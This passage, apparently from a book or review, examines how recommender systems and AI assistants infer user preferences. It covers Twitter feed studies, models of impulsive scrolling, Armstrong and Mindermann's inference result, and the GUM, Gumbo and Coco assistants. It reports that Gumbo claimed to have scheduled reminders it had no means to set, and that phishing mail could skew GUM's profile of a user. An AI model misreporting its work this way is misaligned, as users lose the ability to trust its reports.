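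Overall, users liked the ranked feed very slightly more than the chronological one, and it made them feel a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If engagement were a good measure of what people wanted, users should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets, and they should not have wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's.

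Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with the tweets that Twitter's program selected, but did not record what the same people would have done with each tweet. The program may have chosen some unwanted political tweets because it predicted engagement badly, in which case better predictions would have helped. But people spent extra time on ranked feeds, so bad predictions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

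The chronological feed also reflected more than people's own choices. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those assigned to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The results suggest that people keep following such accounts after they switch the ranking off. Some of the ranking's effect may therefore have been present in both feeds that Milli and colleagues compared.

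### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. For each person, they sorted the 20 or so tweets with those marked "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. If someone marked 8 tweets "yes" and 7 "indifferent", the new feed contained all 8 of the first group and 2 of the second, chosen at random.

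This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the other political side. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

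Whether this counts against using stated wishes depends on what the feed is for. If people want fewer posts from their opponents, a program that removes those posts has learned the preference correctly, and the harm is to public debate. The researchers reduced that harm in the simulation by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward a political opponent. The feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more from their own side. In the example above, the 8 tweets marked "yes" would stay, and only the choice among the 7 would change.

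The simulation used few tweets, about half of which came from Twitter's engagement ranking. People might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more to choose from. They might also have tired of answering questions about 20 tweets, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks.

### Replies written in anger

A later study suggests one way that what users engage with can differ from what they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They also surveyed the users on a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts.

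Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their stated values, but the posts the ranking promoted tended to conflict with those values. Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the conflict appeared mainly in replies. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but Epstein and colleagues found some evidence that the ranking learned more from replies than from more common actions such as likes.

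A program might give a post one point for each like and ten for each reply. If 30 of every 100 readers like one post, and 5 of every 100 write angry replies to another, the second post scores higher, 50 points to 30. The program then shows more posts of the second kind, which attract more angry replies.

The researchers wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the promoted posts conflicted with users' values over four times as much for Democrats as for Republicans. They think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told Gault that there might also be more right-wing content on X, and that explaining the difference would take more research. The study was observational, so it can't establish how much of the conflict the replies caused.

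An angry reply is deliberate, but the program receives the same signal whether the person enjoys arguing and wants more of it or wishes the post had never appeared.

### Impulse and considered preference

Before the smart pantry, Kleinberg used another food example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

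They turned this into a model of a person reading posts. The person's considered self decides whether to open the app and benefits from the posts up to some point, after which it has had enough. But an impulsive self can keep the person scrolling past that point. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post while the considered self still wants to read.
- W is what the person could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
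- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post triggers the impulse to read one more.

If the considered self has a 10 percent chance of being finished after each post, it wants 10 posts on average, or 1/(1 − q). Impulse then adds an average of p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs the person W and brings no benefit. So

average number of posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

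average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and only the pull of the posts changes:

| Chance that a post triggers the impulse (p) | Posts read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

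In the last row, the user would gain 10 and lose 19, so they quit. Engineers who measured only the number of posts read would have seen steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

Studying session length more carefully would not have prevented this. Suppose another feed has no impulsive pull, but its posts are interesting enough that the person, on reflection, wants to read 19 of them. The person again reads 19 posts, but the benefit is 19 instead of 1.

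More use can also be a good sign, because livelier posts may be better ones. If v is 2 + 0.4p in the same example, the benefit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 4.6 when p reaches 0.9. Between p = 0 and p = 0.5, maximizing engagement would help the user.

In this model, the platform harms users by misreading their behavior, even though its only aim is to make them happy. Advertising revenue could make the harm worse.

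The field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues fits the model. Switching people from the chronological to the ranked feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on their wellbeing. This is weak support, since life satisfaction depends on far more than Twitter, and the feed could have brought small benefits that the survey missed.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the considered self. That seems right for someone who wants to stop scrolling and sleep, but it is less clearly right for someone who resolves to read policy reports every evening and enjoys reading jokes instead.

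### The assumption behind every inference

Any program that infers preferences from behavior needs some assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. The usual one is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they make mistakes but choose better options more often, with the odds rising exponentially as the difference in value grows. For two options, A and B,

chance of choosing A = exp(b × value of A) ÷ [exp(b × value of A) + exp(b × value of B)]

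Here exp is the exponential function, and b describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If b is zero, the person chooses at random.

Suppose someone opens an angry thread instead of a calm report 73 times out of 100. If b is 1, the formula implies that the thread is worth 1 unit more to them than the report. If b is 2, the thread is worth half a unit more. If b is −1, meaning the person tends to choose the worse option, the report is worth 1 unit more. All three versions predict the same choices. Researchers rule out the last one by assuming that b is positive, but observing more choices between these two options would not test that assumption.

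The formula also treats mistakes as random. If a person stays up scrolling on 90 nights out of 100 and regrets it every time, then with b at 1, the estimated value of scrolling is still about 2.2 units higher than that of sleep. Data from another thousand such nights would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They split an explanation of behavior into a set of preferences and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those preferences into actions. Here are three explanations of a person who always opens the thread:

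| Value of the thread | Value of the report | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the option with the higher value |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Opens threads regardless of value |

All three people behave identically, but their preferences differ. The first pursues what they want, the second has the opposite preferences and acts against them, and the third opens threads despite having no preference between the two.

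Any set of preferences fits any behavior perfectly, however complicated the behavior is, if it is paired with a planner that ignores the preferences and produces the observed actions. The actions therefore cannot rule out any preferences. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can include what they do there too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program starts with a full description of what the person would do in every situation, and it still cannot infer what the person wants.

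Opposite preferences can explain the same action even when a person is acting sensibly. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Calling makes sense if she wants his money and thinks he is unlikely to have the tens, but also if she wants to flatter him by letting him win and thinks from his confidence that he has them.

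### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the possibility that a person hates what they pursue. The ordinary explanation, that the person wants it, seems simpler. But Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and on that measure the perverse explanation is hardly longer. It needs only two extra minus signs, one on the preferences and one on the planner.

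The explanation without preferences does even better. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. With a few more instructions, one can run it, keep the behavior and discard the preferences. So "the person just does these things" is always about as short as the shortest explanation available, and so is "whatever the person does is exactly what they want".

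A sensible explanation, in which the person has real wishes and makes particular mistakes, is probably longer because it has to specify how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that makes any chosen explanation short.

The perverse person is not a practical worry, because nobody building a feed would take that explanation seriously. But people reject it because of what they already believe about others, and the proof shows that some such belief has to come from outside the behavioral record. The assumption that people usually do what they want was probably good enough for much of the early agents' work. The dispute over Twitter's feed is harder because both sides hold plausible assumptions about whether an angry reply is a choice or a lapse.

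### Adding what people say and how they err

Designers can supply the missing assumption by building in known facts about human error. The model of chips and salad assumes an impulsive self, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had earlier written programs that inferred biases such as shortsightedness along with preferences. But such programs also need to account for how a bias varies from one choice to another. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a program that corrected both equally would get at least one of them wrong.

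Another way is to ask people. Suppose someone keeps opening angry threads, and it is equally likely that they want to see them or that they open them on impulse and would rather not. If they would click the same way in either case, the chance of each explanation stays at 50 percent however many clicks the program records. Now suppose the person says they don't want such threads. If people answer this kind of question correctly 80 percent of the time, the chance that this person is acting on impulse rises to 80 percent.

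Answering a survey is also behavior, and inferring what people want from their answers requires an assumption about how their wishes shape those answers. If people reported their wishes correctly only 55 percent of the time, saying they wanted something would raise the chance that they did from 50 percent to just 55 percent.

Platforms already combine engagement with what users say they want to some extent. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But survey answers and clicks on "show less" are rare compared with other behavior, so engagement still dominates ranking.

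Researchers have proposed ways to combine behavior and stated preferences more closely. An earlier version of the audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), describes a method that counts passive behavior only to the extent that it agrees with people's stated wishes and helps predict them. Another method judges recommendations by when people return to the platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the considered self decides when to return, so this should be better evidence of what people want than how long they stay.

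A platform could also ask users about their general values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to each value on a list. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Setting these weights takes far fewer answers than rating every post. However, Epstein warned in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that such feeds might do little more than echo people's tastes.

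### When stated wishes mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than surveys, because what people say may not predict what they do, and participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Careless answers do less harm than idealized ones because asking again helps correct them. If mistakes are random and people are right 80 percent of the time, a second "no" in the example above raises the chance of impulse from 80 to about 94 percent. If the person said "no" because they want to be someone who avoids angry threads, they will probably say it again, and the second answer adds almost no information.

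For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had said in a survey that they wanted high-quality news but had often engaged with posts from less reliable sources. To give them less reason to make themselves look good, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose posts from more reliable sources and thought the result more satisfying than an engagement-based feed. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the imaginary person would find entertaining or relevant.

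This suggests that the wish for better news was more than an attempt to impress the interviewer. But people may follow their ideals even more closely when choosing for somebody else. The researchers also excluded people whose answers and behavior agreed, so the interviews don't show how common the conflict is.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, while the heaviest users of social media prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent. Heavy users may use social media more because they like what the ranking shows them, or they may have come to like it through use. A platform that learns from total engagement gives these users the most weight, whereas a survey that counts everyone equally finds more support for the chronological feed.

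## Assistants that watch the screen: GUM and Coco

Some recent assistants watch the whole screen, whereas Twitter's ranking program could learn only from what people did on Twitter, and the calendar agents only from what they did in their calendars. Large language models can read almost anything on a screen, so designers no longer have to choose in advance which features to record, the way Kozierok and Maes chose their thirty-two features of a meeting.

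GUM, short for "general user model", turns screenshots, mail and notifications into plain sentences about the user. Shaikh, Horvitz (who designed LookOut) and colleagues describe it in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025).

### From screenshots to sentences

One model transcribes the screenshots and describes what the user did. A second model explains what this suggests about the user, sums it up in a sentence, and rates its confidence in that sentence from 1 to 10, which GUM rescales to between 0 and 1. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, GUM might record with a confidence of 1.0 that the user has an invitation. It might also record that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 0.4, because nothing on the screen states this.

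The MIT agents calculated their confidence from distances between cases, whereas GUM asks the language model to rate its confidence as a number. The researchers instruct the model to be conservative, since a user may have only glanced at an application that appears on the screen.

GUM then searches for older sentences on the same subject and has the language model revise them in light of the new one. In one example, GUM first records that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and later that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Both sentences have a confidence of 6 out of 10. GUM replaces the older one with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at a confidence of 10. The new sentence goes beyond the evidence, because "distracted" is a judgement about the user's attention. Revision can also lower a sentence's confidence when observations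 conflict. If the confidence reaches zero, GUM keeps the sentence but normally leaves it out of searches.

Each sentence also has its own rate of decay, chosen by the language model. When GUM searches its record, it reduces the relevance of older sentences as follows:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay rate × age in days)

With a decay rate of 0.6, a sentence about a bug the user is fixing keeps exp(−1.2), or 30 percent, of its relevance after one day. With a rate of 0.1, it keeps 82 percent after a day and 25 percent after a week. The paper's examples seem to reverse the scale, giving a rate of 1.0 to the lasting fact that someone is a doctoral student, which would lose 86 percent of its relevance after one day under the printed formula.

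Letting each sentence fade at its own rate handles changes in a person's habits better than the MIT agents' rule of deleting the oldest case. GUM could let a sentence about a student's Tuesday class fade sooner than one about a dislike of mornings. But the language model estimates the rate when it writes the sentence, without measuring how long the person's habits have lasted.

### Two hundred emails

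In a test of GUM, 18 people, most from a university, each gave it the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inbox. Each then judged 30 of the resulting sentences, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They judged 76 percent of the full system's sentences right.

This evaluation compares inferences with people's explicit judgements, which the tests of the MIT agents and CAP did not do. However, a program can be accurate by stating the obvious. Shaikh and colleagues point out that "the user is using their computer" would always be right. One sentence that participants marked as correct said that the person was aware that investments can lose money. The reduced versions of the system were almost as accurate as the full one, at 73 and 74 percent, although participants preferred the full system's sentences in direct comparisons.

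The versions differed more in how well their confidence matched the results. The researchers measured this with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the sentence is right and 0 if it is wrong. A sentence with a confidence of 0.8 therefore adds 0.04 to the total if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a program that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

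The full system scored 0.17. A version that could revise recent sentences but could not search for older ones scored 0.36, worse than it would have scored by always giving 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so this version revised its sentences without the evidence it needed.

A program that gave every sentence a confidence of 0.76 would score 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, without distinguishing right sentences from wrong ones. GUM's score of 0.17 is only slightly better. Its confidence was still useful at the top of the scale, where participants judged every sentence to be right. Most of its calibration error came from giving correct sentences too little confidence, which is safer than giving wrong ones too much if an assistant will act on them.

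One participant found that GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. The MIT mail agent learned from what users did with their messages, but GUM also learns from what other people wrote, which is not the user's behavior. Anyone who can send the user a message may therefore be able to change what the assistant infers about them. Shaikh and colleagues suggest filtering out such messages or asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

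### Why a true sentence may not lead to wanted help

The researchers also built Gumbo, a GUM-based assistant that suggests tasks and tries to carry them out. Five people, who all knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, installed it on their computers. Gumbo watched silently for a day and then made suggestions for four days.

Participants said 79 percent of the sampled sentences about them were right, but they rated only 25 percent of the suggestions as strong or excellent, the top two points on a seven-point scale. The Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than always giving a confidence of 0.5, again mainly because GUM was underconfident.

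The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a suggestion rated 5 out of 7 may still have been useful. All five participants were excited about at least one suggestion, and two wanted to keep using Gumbo. One participant received a plan for a cross-country move that accounted for a roommate, a budget and the move-in date. Even so, many accurate inferences about the participants did not reliably lead to help they valued.

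Gumbo had the same problem as the Office Assistant's letter prompt, which was often right about the task but not about whether the person wanted help. Gumbo sometimes suggested a task that the person was just finishing or had already done. GUM's sentence about the person could still be accurate in these cases, since the person was working on that task. Gumbo did better with another participant, who was planning a honeymoon, because GUM had recorded that this person enjoyed planning trips. It offered a few ideas instead of a complete plan, and the participant was glad it hadn't tried to redo the whole schedule. The useful knowledge here was how the person wanted to be helped, which Schiaffino and Amandi had tried to learn separately.

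People can object to having a sentence about them recorded even when it is true. One participant would have hidden the sentences about their abilities "even if they were true". Another was uncomfortable that GUM had saved inferences about sensitive topics. GUM's privacy check, which estimates what a person would be willing to have recorded, had inferred from the participant's conversations with other people that saving them was acceptable. But people often tell a friend things that they would not want a program to store.

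A suggestion is welcome only if the sentence it is based on is true, the person wants help with that task, the moment suits them, and the assistant can do the work. If the first condition holds 79 percent of the time and each of the others 70 percent, independently, only 27 percent of suggestions will be welcome. Making every sentence true would raise this only to 34 percent.

Participants judged that 21 percent of Gumbo's suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no access to the notification system. Current models would probably complete many of these tasks. But even if every such suggestion had become strong or excellent, at most 46 percent of all suggestions would have been rated that highly.

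Gumbo decides which suggestions to show using LookOut's expected-utility rule, with a language model estimating the costs and benefits. Too many suggestions still got through because the rule doesn't account for how many the user has just seen. The researchers therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion per minute, which still allows 480 in an eight-hour day. Users could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but GUM treated this feedback as just another observation, and Gumbo had no separate way to learn when a person wanted to be left alone.

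### Learning when to step in

Coco, a desktop assistant from NVIDIA and several partner institutions, does try to learn this. It uses GUM's method to build a long-term memory of the user, then adjusts its decisions about offering help according to the user's reactions (Shao, Bian and colleagues, *Deep Personalization*, 2026).

A fairly small model on the user's hardware examines recent screenshots, describes what the user is doing and decides whether to offer help. If so, a small pop-up appears with a brief description and a button labeled "Help me with this". The full suggestion appears only if the user clicks the button.

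Coco treats a click as evidence that its offer was appropriate. If the user dismisses the pop-up or ignores it until it disappears, Coco treats that as evidence that the offer was inappropriate. If it learned only from these reactions, Coco could avoid mistakes by making fewer offers, but it would then get less feedback to correct this. So it also looks back for missed opportunities, when it stayed silent but the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI tool. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are not confirmed preferences.

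From these examples, Coco writes rules and adds them to its own instructions. One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined the rules it wrote. By the second day, Coco had learned that the researcher often wanted help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it had learned to offer help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the researcher welcomed help with writing missing text but preferred to insert checked material alone.

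These rules describe when help is wanted, which the MIT agents' stored cases did not. They are also easy to read, and Coco's interface lets people edit or reject them. The researchers disabled editing during their user study to measure only what Coco learned by itself. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and have more influence over it.

### What the rise in Coco's score means

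Ten people used Coco for a week during their ordinary computer work. The researchers counted three kinds of events:

- A *hit* was a suggestion that received a thumbs-up.
- A *false alarm* was a suggestion that received a thumbs-down, or a pop-up that the person dismissed or ignored.
- A *miss* was a direct request for help when Coco had stayed silent.

They combined these into an *F1 score*, which balances precision, here the share of offers that were hits, against recall, the share of wanted help that Coco offered:

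F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

With 4 hits, 6 false alarms and 2 misses, precision is 40 percent, recall is 67 percent and F1 is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5.

Over the week, the average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten people had a score of zero because Coco had made no suggestions they found helpful. If 0.199 was the average for that day, the other four must already have averaged about 0.50, so the improvement could have come almost entirely from the six who started at zero. That would still be valuable, but Coco would have gotten past its cold start without continuing to improve for everyone.

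The score also undercounts misses, as Shao and colleagues note, because people may want help without asking for it. This is a serious gap for Coco, which is meant to help people who do not realize that AI could be useful. Such people will not ask for help, so the researchers will not count a miss. If the example above included ten such moments and they were counted, F1 would fall from 0.5 to 0.31. The score can also rise when Coco's suggestions are no better. If the person in the example stopped asking Coco for help, the two misses would disappear and F1 would rise to 0.57.

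The count of false alarms is also uncertain, since a person may not respond to a pop-up if they are busy or have not seen it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey that discusses similar assistants in glasses, advises designers not to treat every dismissal as a permanent preference or every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit. A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click, but people usually give it before they know how useful the help will be.

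The study reports no comparison group using a version of Coco that did not learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to the program. One participant took up Coco's suggestion of generating quiz questions while she studied and kept using it, and Coco got better at offering it. She seems to have benefited, but her habits changed along with Coco's predictions.

### A head start from simulated people

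Both assistants needed time to become useful. Gumbo made no suggestions on its first day, while Coco made offers from the start but gave most of its users nothing helpful that day. If an assistant makes mistakes early, people may switch it off before it has learned enough to help them.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to shorten this period with simulated people. They had language models act out a week in the life of each of 1,000 invented characters and express preferences about an assistant's behavior, including its timing, independence and style. They trained an assistant on these interactions, then let it adapt to each real user through simple feedback.

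This resembles the MIT researchers' idea of consulting other people's agents, except that the other people are invented. In a study, 34 real participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort increased over several sessions. But they were responding to scenarios, so the study does not show how the assistant would fit into their own working days.

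### Coco's simulated users

Shao and colleagues also used simulated people to test Coco on a larger scale. Their benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, pairs moments from recordings of 108 long computer tasks with descriptions of four kinds of user. One wants to hand over repetitive work, for example, while another prefers to learn and welcomes help mainly when stuck. They used a language model, Kimi-K2.6, to label whether each user would want help at each moment, based on the user's description.

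The table gives F1 scores for Coco with the same 9-billion-parameter model as in the user study. The last column shows the score a program would get by offering help at every moment, calculated from the benchmark's published counts.

| Simulated user | Moments when help was wanted | No personal information | Written description of the user | Learning from examples | Always offering help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
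| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Eager, hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Reserved, wants drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.186 | 0.393 | 0.483 | 0.44 |

On average, learning from examples worked better than giving the model the description that Kimi-K2.6 had used to decide what the user wanted. This may be because a description such as "welcomes help when stuck" does not specify how stuck the person has to be, which examples can show. But the description worked better for the user who wanted drafts.

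The comparison's design also favored learning. The program received a yes-or-no answer for every training moment, while a real user reacts only to the offers they see. Its instructions for learning also included the reason for each answer, and Kimi-K2.6 was told to base those reasons on the user's preferences, so the program could pick up much of the written description indirectly.

Always offering help would have earned nearly as high an F1 score as learning on average, and a higher one for three of the four users. This is partly because F1 gives no credit for correctly staying silent. Learning made the right decision at 78 percent of moments on average, compared with about 35 percent for constant offers, so people would probably prefer the assistant that learned.

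### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users let researchers compare learning methods under identical conditions without recording anyone's screen. Researchers can also use them to test whether a method recovers a known preference, as in the MIT calendar tests. But in OSWorld-Persona, a decision counts as correct if it matches Kimi-K2.6's prediction of what a certain kind of person would want. The researchers also kept a decision only if the model repeated it in two further runs. This removed random errors, but it probably also removed many of the borderline moments that would be hardest for a real assistant to judge.

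Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The models also rated the agents more favorably than the people did. The people were also acting out instructions, so the models could differ even more from real customers.

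Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that this choice changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Customer service begins with a request, whereas Gumbo and Coco have to decide when to interrupt. The best evidence on timing comes from Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, who recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and noted when people turned to an AI tool. They then gave a language model the same possible moments and let it decide when to ask for help. They compared the timing of the requests using a measure of *burstiness*:

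burstiness = (s − m) ÷ (s + m)

Here m is the average gap between requests and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. People scored 0.787, so the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the average gap. They made many requests close together, then none for a long time. The language model scored 0.166, or a standard deviation of only 1.4 times the average. An assistant trained on the model's requests would learn to expect requests spaced much more evenly than people's are.

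Training on real data also produced better predictions than training on synthetic data. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 741 real examples, and it correctly judged whether help was needed 74.0 percent of the time. The same model was right 62.1 percent of the time when trained on as many synthetic examples, and 57.3 percent without either kind of training. The test used real data, which gave the real examples an advantage, but an assistant on someone's computer would face real behavior too.

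Even these recordings do not fully capture when people want help. Tang and colleagues counted a moment as calling for help if the person had turned to an AI tool. A model trained on these data can learn when people ask for help, but the data, like Coco's count of misses, leave out help that people would have welcomed but did not think to request.

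## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings

Coco learned from one person at a time, but companies train chat assistants largely on ratings from many people. The model writes responses to a prompt, and a program scores them, partly by predicting how much people will like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A rating is explicit feedback, so it should be better evidence of what people want than a click or an ignored pop-up. One way to check this is to ask people what they want from an assistant and compare their answers with the responses they rate highly.

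In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data for such a comparison in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Most participants then held about six conversations, some about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message in about 50 words. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, and later explained why they chose the best one.

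According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is still the only public dataset that combines a survey of each person's preferences with that person's numerical ratings of several responses to the same prompt. PRISM's participants largely agreed that helpfulness and factuality mattered, giving both an average importance of almost 90. They agreed much less about which models they preferred. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a person's favorite when shown with three others chosen at random.

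Kirk and colleagues noticed that the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with their later reasons for choosing a response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how stated priorities related to ratings, using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 of the participants.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message, so differences between requests, or between strict and generous raters, did not affect the result. They estimated how many rating points went with each feature of the text:

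rating = typical rating in that conversation + the sum of weight × feature + adjustments for the model and its position on the screen

Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.1. None of these features was among the qualities in the survey.

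The researchers then let each weight vary with the person's stated priorities:

weight for this person = average weight + c × importance the person gave the quality

If people who say they care about a quality also reward it more, c is positive. But this test needs a measure of each quality, and the result depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure of the quality | Average c |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | 0.08 |
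| A combination of text features that predicted people's impressions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

Only the last two values differ clearly from zero. For factuality, the only text feature was the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words, so a response full of invented dates would score well. The last measure was based on how factual other participants had found that model's answers. The effect vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the scores for a different quality, so it did not come only from a general preference for good models.

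Even the largest effect is modest. Someone who gave factuality one standard deviation more importance than they gave the average quality would give about 0.9 more points to a model that was one standard deviation more factual, which is a sixth of the effect of length.

The researchers learned more about length from people's written comments. After a conversation, participants could describe what they would have liked. Seven percent asked at least once for shorter answers, while 24 percent asked for longer ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that if someone asks for shorter answers in one of five other conversations and never asks for longer ones, that person's weight on length falls from about 5.6 points to 4.3. Such a person still tends to rate longer answers higher, but less so than other people do.

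This relationship also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. But the relative importance people gave the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they put on length. The program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests about length, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why people's words and ratings differ

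One explanation is that people don't know what influences their ratings. Longer responses seemed more factual to participants, and the reasons they gave for choosing a response closely matched such impressions but were almost unrelated to its measured length. A person might sincerely say "I chose it for the facts" without realizing that the response seemed factual because it was long. However, the impression may often have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts. Chen and colleagues had no independent checks of accuracy to settle this.

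It seems more likely that the result changed with the measure because the text features poorly captured what people meant by words such as "factual" than because people didn't know what they valued. If they didn't know, their stated priorities should have failed to predict their ratings under all three measures. Averages of many people's impressions are also less noisy than a single text feature, which may account for some of the difference.

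Preferences also depend on the conversation. Length added 1.7 points more to ratings in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and refusals lowered ratings less. A single length slider could not represent the preferences of someone who wants a short recipe but a thorough discussion of abortion.

Finally, six conversations per person may be too few to infer individual preferences. People did differ consistently in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 11 prefers shorter answers.

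The difficulty is finding out which person that is. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that even if people differed as much as estimated, the correlation for length would be only 0.044. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much more data would help:

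reliability with k times as much data = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of the estimate from about three conversations, half of a person's total. With r at 0.044, reliability reaches 0.5 when k is about 22, or more than 60 conversations with several rated answers in each. That would be a very long cold start, and many GroupLens users stopped rating within weeks.

These explanations can all be partly true, but the shortage of data matters most for an assistant that has to predict what someone will like. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no personal information, put two responses in the right order 65.8 percent of the time. The table shows what happened to this accuracy when Chen and colleagues changed the model:

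| Change to the model | Change in correct predictions per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments from other conversations | +13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +13 |
| Add the person's stated priorities, matched to text features | −23 |
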